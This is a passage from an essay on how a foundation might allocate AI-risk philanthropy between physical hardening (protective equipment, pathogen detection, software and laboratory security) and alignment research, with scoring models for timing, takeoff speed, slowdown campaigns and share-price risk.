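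It is also unclear how much will go to AI risk. Nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share. Anthropic's named commitments so far include three outside hardening and alignment research: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area.

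Suppose 5 per cent of new giving goes to AI risk, half to each field. The table shows what the next dollar would then be worth compared with today. It assumes logarithmic returns and current spending of $250 million on alignment grants and $3.5 billion on cyber hardening. The hardening figure comes from the earlier table and counts 1 per cent of general security spending.

| New giving per year | Extra for each field | Next alignment dollar | Next cyber hardening dollar |
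|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $100 million | 71% of today's value | 97% |
| $40 billion | $1 billion | 20% | 78% |

The same inflow would crowd alignment research much faster than hardening, because less is spent on alignment research now. Counting AI companies' own alignment work would narrow the difference, and counting only AI-specific grants as hardening spending would remove it. Donors who work at AI companies might also favour alignment research, which they know best. Resolution already describes the challenge for safety nonprofits as turning extra capital into progress.

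The new money also depends on takeoff speed. If AI progress disappoints investors, share prices will probably fall, and giving with them. That would happen in the slower scenarios, where hardening has the most time to work. If progress is very fast, the shares may become very valuable before their owners are allowed to sell them. A foundation whose endowment doesn't depend on AI shares should therefore expect money like its own to be scarcer, and so more valuable, in a slow takeoff than today's forecasts of giving suggest.

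## Which projects should be funded first, and when?

A foundation cannot buy hardening or alignment research in general. It buys masks, software repairs or a mathematician's time, and two projects under the same heading can have very little in common. Four questions help to rank single projects:

1. How long will it take before people are using the result?
2. At which takeoff speeds would the result help?
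3. Would it also help against misuse or natural disasters?
4. Will someone else pay for it?

### How long until it works

Let *L* be the number of years a project takes, and *D* the average number of years until people need it. If the need is equally likely to arise in any month, the chance that the project is ready first is

e^(−*L*/*D*).

If *D* is four years, a six-month project has an 88 per cent chance of being ready, a two-year project 61 per cent and a five-year project 29 per cent.

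Existing factories can make masks, but a buyer who waits for an emergency has to queue. In early 2020, 3M roughly doubled its output of N95 masks within a few months, then took most of the rest of the year to double it again. If disposable masks cost a dollar each, the foundation's $100 million would buy 100 million, enough for a million essential workers to use one a day for 100 days. Manufacturers typically give them a shelf life of about five years, after which somebody would have to replace them.

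Pathogen detection takes longer. The US government launched a national wastewater testing network in September 2020 and had more than 1,000 sites about two years later. But that network tested for a virus scientists had already identified. Finding an unfamiliar one means reading most of the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and produces results that are harder to interpret.

Software repairs can be quick, as the month-long British exercise showed. Securing the machines that run pumps and power lines can take longer, because utilities often keep them for 10 to 15 years and some cannot run newer software. Laboratory security also involves both quick and slow work. Within months, a company can restrict who may copy its models, but RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations.

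For alignment theory, the only firm dates are for hiring, such as Resolution's two-year build-up. A new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, wants 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody can say when they will prove anything useful.

Empirical work on current models can start almost immediately on a small budget. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for studies of open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Grants from the Alignment Project typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

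### Ranking six projects

Every entry in the next table is a judgement, including the lead times, which are only partly based on the figures above. The takeoff columns show whether the finished result would help.

| Project | Years until in use | Fast | Middling | Slow | Also helps against | Chance nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled protective equipment | 1 | Some | Yes | Yes | Misuse, natural disasters | 60% |
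| Pathogen detection | 2 | No | Some | Yes | Misuse, natural disasters | 60% |
| Hospital and utility software | 0.5 | No | Some | Yes | Misuse | 40% |
| Security at AI laboratories | 2 | Some | Yes | Yes | Misuse | 50% |
| Alignment theory | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither | 70% |
| Empirical alignment work | 1 | Some | Yes | Yes | Misuse | 30% |

Each project's score is the product of four numbers. The first is the average of these answers, counting "yes" as 1, "some" as a half and "no" as 0, and using the earlier scenario weights of 30, 40 and 30 per cent. The others are the chance that the project is ready, the chance that nobody else pays for it, and a breadth factor. The breadth factor is 1, plus a half if the project also helps against misuse and another half if it helps against natural disasters. With *D* at four years, protective equipment scores 0.78 × 0.85 × 0.6 × 2, or 0.79.

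| Project | Score if *D* is 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled protective equipment | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Security at AI laboratories | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Pathogen detection | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Empirical alignment work | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Hospital and utility software | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Alignment theory | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Protective equipment comes first at every value of *D*. The estimates for the other five projects are too close and too rough to rank them, except that theory falls far behind if people will need it within a couple of years.

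The score leaves out how much harm each project would prevent once in use. With *D* at four years, masks score about three times as high as theory, so theory should still come first if a success there would prevent more than three times as much expected harm per dollar as masks would. A funder who thinks a takeover is ten times as bad as an engineered outbreak could easily believe that, but one who worries mainly about misuse would fund masks first.

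The projects also depend on each other. Stockpiled masks protect nobody until a health authority knows to hand them out, and an early warning is of limited use to a hospital with nothing to give its staff. A funder that favors either project should check that someone is paying for the other.

### Will someone else pay?

The last column of the first table is the hardest to fill in because other funders' plans are changing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million to $65 million and then to more than $150 million. The $1 billion is about four times the total of the alignment grants named in the earlier comparison.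 Although it also covers other work, alignment research is probably more crowded than that comparison suggested.

Companies may pay for some hardening out of self-interest. Jackson argues that a firm or country that handles AI accidents well could overtake one that adopted AI sooner, because it would keep more of the benefits. That gives a large hospital chain a reason to buy its own defences, but a small water utility with the same reason may still lack the money.

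*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that most activities that would help have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. One of its examples is security software for AI developers. Without a founder, a foundation with $100 million can do very little there, so the 50 per cent for laboratory security overstates what money alone would achieve.

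Coefficient Giving has responded with Project Tailwind, a call for founders. Astral Codex Ten reports that it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for teams with a strong record. *Project Tailwind* calls talent the bottleneck and describes a bounty for people who refer a successful founder. A smaller foundation could copy the bounty cheaply.

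The fourth question can also do damage if every funder asks it. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) warns that donors who pay only when a project would otherwise fail reward organisations for putting their best work at risk. A group that sensibly secured its core budget would look less deserving than one that spent the money on something else. Funders can avoid this by agreeing to share the cost of good projects, although each would then fund less work that would otherwise not have happened.

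### What can wait for better AI

Physical defences must be started early to be ready in time, but research may get cheaper later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find drug candidates much faster, later discoveries will far outnumber today's, and the early effort will matter only for the years before then.

But people can't leave everything to later AI, because some dangers arrive early and treaties take years to negotiate. The paper also points out that training people takes time and that some opportunities close, as when governments settle on a rule and keep it for decades.

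By that test, funding for masks and outbreak detection can't wait, because a dangerous outbreak could come first and factories and laboratories need time. Security at AI laboratories can't wait either, since nobody can take back a stolen model. Routine alignment experiments are the best to postpone. Alignment theory falls in between. AI may eventually prove the theorems, but people have to learn the field before they can judge whether a theorem is about the right problem.

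Suppose the foundation can spend its $100 million now or in two years, *D* is four years, and a project takes one year whenever it starts. Masks bought now have a 78 per cent chance of being ready in time, compared with 47 per cent for masks bought in two years, so waiting reduces their value by about two-fifths.

If AI makes routine alignment experiments five times cheaper over those two years, a dollar spent then will buy five times as much research. The added experiments will be less useful on average, because the best ones come first. If usefulness grows with the square root of the amount of research, waiting scores 1.06, against 0.78 for spending now. If usefulness grew in proportion to the amount of research, waiting would score 5 × 0.47, or 2.36.

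Waiting could still fail in a fast takeoff, where research might stay expensive until a few weeks before it was too late. If there is a 30 per cent chance of this happening, and the patient funder would then get nothing, the score for waiting drops to 0.74, slightly worse than spending now. So on these numbers, waiting and spending now are about equally good, even for the work that AI is most likely to make cheaper.

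Spending now can also let AI help sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests collecting specialised data and writing well-defined questions, so that AI can start on a problem as soon as it is able to. Even a few months could matter when AI is improving quickly. For alignment, this is a reason to pay people to build benchmarks now and leave many of the experiments that use them until later.

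Some people would keep some money in reserve. *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, Forethought, 2026) discusses why it could be valuable to spend philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion. A donor could then buy far more research than today's field can supply. But companies racing each other might keep their best systems and most of their computing power for themselves, so the reserve would be safer if the donor also had a contract for computing power.

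Coefficient Giving disagrees, arguing that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. It is also preparing for a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be large enough to use them. Its staff stand to benefit from a growing field, but the argument fits what is known about hiring at Resolution.

Even if donors don't choose to wait, much of the new money might take years to reach projects because there are so few grantmakers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and is hiring grantmakers, so neither is a neutral source on this. Still, a donor who plans to give in 2028 should probably choose an adviser well before then.

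### Paying for more time

A funder could also spend money on slowing AI development. This third option makes both hardening and alignment research more valuable because it raises *D*.

The projects that take longest gain most when *D* rises. An increase from four years to five raises the score for alignment theory by 22 per cent, for detection and laboratory security by 11 per cent, and for masks by 5 per cent. If funders had put $500 million into each of the six projects, the extra year would be worth about as much as another $250 million spread the same way. A $25 million campaign would then break even if it had a one-in-ten chance of gaining the extra year.

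MIRI would consider this a strange way to value a slowdown. It says in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that extra time matters only if humanity uses it to change course, which for MIRI means halting before anyone builds a superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten, MIRI is collecting names for a march on Washington that it will hold if 100,000 people sign up.

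Other funders give partly for the same reason. The essay *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes funding only work that might delay or avert a misaligned superintelligence, including alignment research ambitious enough to apply to superintelligence. That strategy would exclude most of the hardening projects in the table.

One objection to funding work on a slowdown is that it will fail politically and the money will be wasted. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to "pace the frontier" of AI, which Astral Codex Ten welcomes as one step of many. But it is much easier for a company to agree in public than to delay a product. Some employees are organising to hold their chief executives to the commitment, and a funder might achieve more by helping them than by seeking another promise.

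If one country slows down and another does not, development could also move to the second country. The world may then gain little extra time, and a less careful developer may take the lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that rules meant to slow AI would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they could help the countries that ignored them.

Protesters have tried to get around this problem. In July, StopTheRace.AI asked AI companies to promise to pause if every other major company did the same, including the Chinese ones. Two companies had already suggested that they might favour such a pause, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. A conditional promise is easy to make and gives rivals no advantage, but a single refusal cancels it. If ten companies each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten would agree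 is only about 35 per cent.

A slowdown could also make takeoff faster. If researchers stopped improving AI while factories went on making chips, they would restart with far more computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests starting the intelligence explosion earlier, so that it begins with less room for software improvement and its fastest period is easier to manage. But an earlier start would shorten the period before takeoff, when a foundation could build most of its physical defences. A funder who wants both a longer wait and a slower takeoff should therefore favour limits on chip production as well as AI research.

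American tax law penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying, so many of them could not fund a campaign for new laws. They could instead fund research into how countries would check that others were keeping to an agreement. The conditional promise and the international rules would both depend on these checks.

### If the money disappears

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude estimated the chance at 10 per cent, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the largest safety funders hold much of their wealth in AI, as the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation plainly do.

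Grantees need steady payments, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent is worse for them than the average loss of 8 per cent suggests. If the foundation holds its $100 million in AI shares and promises a detection network $20 million a year for five years, an early crash of that size would leave enough for one year, and the network might close before it had detected anything.

A fixed promise backed by shares works much like a debt. The AI investment fund Situational Awareness had bought its public shares with borrowed money, so it had to sell them in August after some of its main holdings fell by around 30 per cent (Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness Is a Warning Sign*). Those holdings were still worth far more than a year earlier. A foundation that promises too much could likewise be right about AI in the long run and still be unable to pay its grantees in full.

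Something similar happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with a large charitable fund. People had left their jobs to start projects, relying on the fund's money. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) has a sense that grantmaking may be returning to the freewheeling style of that year. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Such speed has advantages, but it leaves less time to ask what happens to the staff if the next payment doesn't come.

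A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that a crash might not matter much, since money would be worth far less in a world where AI had stalled. That is plausible for work on imminent takeover, but much less so for hardening against misuse, because attackers could still use existing models. A crash could also have a cause other than weak technology. Chen mentions that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a different system.

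Donors can reduce the danger by selling some shares before they make long-term commitments, or by paying for a whole project at the start. *Most donors get risk wrong* observes that many people keep the money they plan to give in a single company's stock, then give it only to the organisations with the most evidence. This field would do better if donors invested safely and took more risk in their grants. A long shot such as alignment theory needs a funder who can tolerate failure, which is easier for someone whose own money is safe.

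### Events that should move money

A funder should decide in advance what would change its mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing on a trigger point for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half of machine learning researchers' work, because people may otherwise not notice the start if it comes in a series of modest steps. The table adds other events, with thresholds set by judgement.

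| Event | Move money | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI does half of a leading company's research, and outside evaluators find progress at least three times as fast as before | From new physical defences to laboratory security and alignment methods that companies can adopt within months | Less time remains, and a fast takeoff looks more likely |
| AI does half of the research, but progress stays less than twice as fast for a year | From alignment work that companies would do anyway to hardening | A slow takeoff looks more likely |
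| A new trial finds that AI helps many novices succeed at dangerous laboratory work | From alignment research to masks and detection | More people could cause an outbreak |
| A defence for hospital or utility software stops several new models in a row in realistic tests | From alignment research to installing it widely | The defence is likely to last |
| The next model easily beats that defence | From that defence to alignment research | The money would buy only a short delay |
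| Thieves copy a leading model | From guarding that model to defences outside the company | The theft is irreversible |
| A theoretical method works in a company's trial | From hardening to larger trials of the method | A long shot has become a likely success |
| A government sets up a lasting budget for masks or detection | From those projects to alignment research | Someone else is paying |
| Leading countries agree to a slowdown and can check it | From quick fixes to theory, detection and new utility equipment | Slow projects have time to finish |

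In autumn 2026, Anthropic put the share of its research led by AI at 26 per cent, and METR put the speed-up at about twofold, so neither of the first two events had happened. Both could happen within a year, and they would call for opposite changes in funding, so a funder that tracked only how much work AI was doing could move its money in the wrong direction.

Moving all the uncommitted money after one event would be a mistake, because a test can be wrong and a government can cancel a budget. The foundation could redirect a quarter of that money after each event and leave existing grants alone. A half-built detection network may be worth much less than half as much as a finished one, so stopping it early would waste much of what the foundation had already spent.
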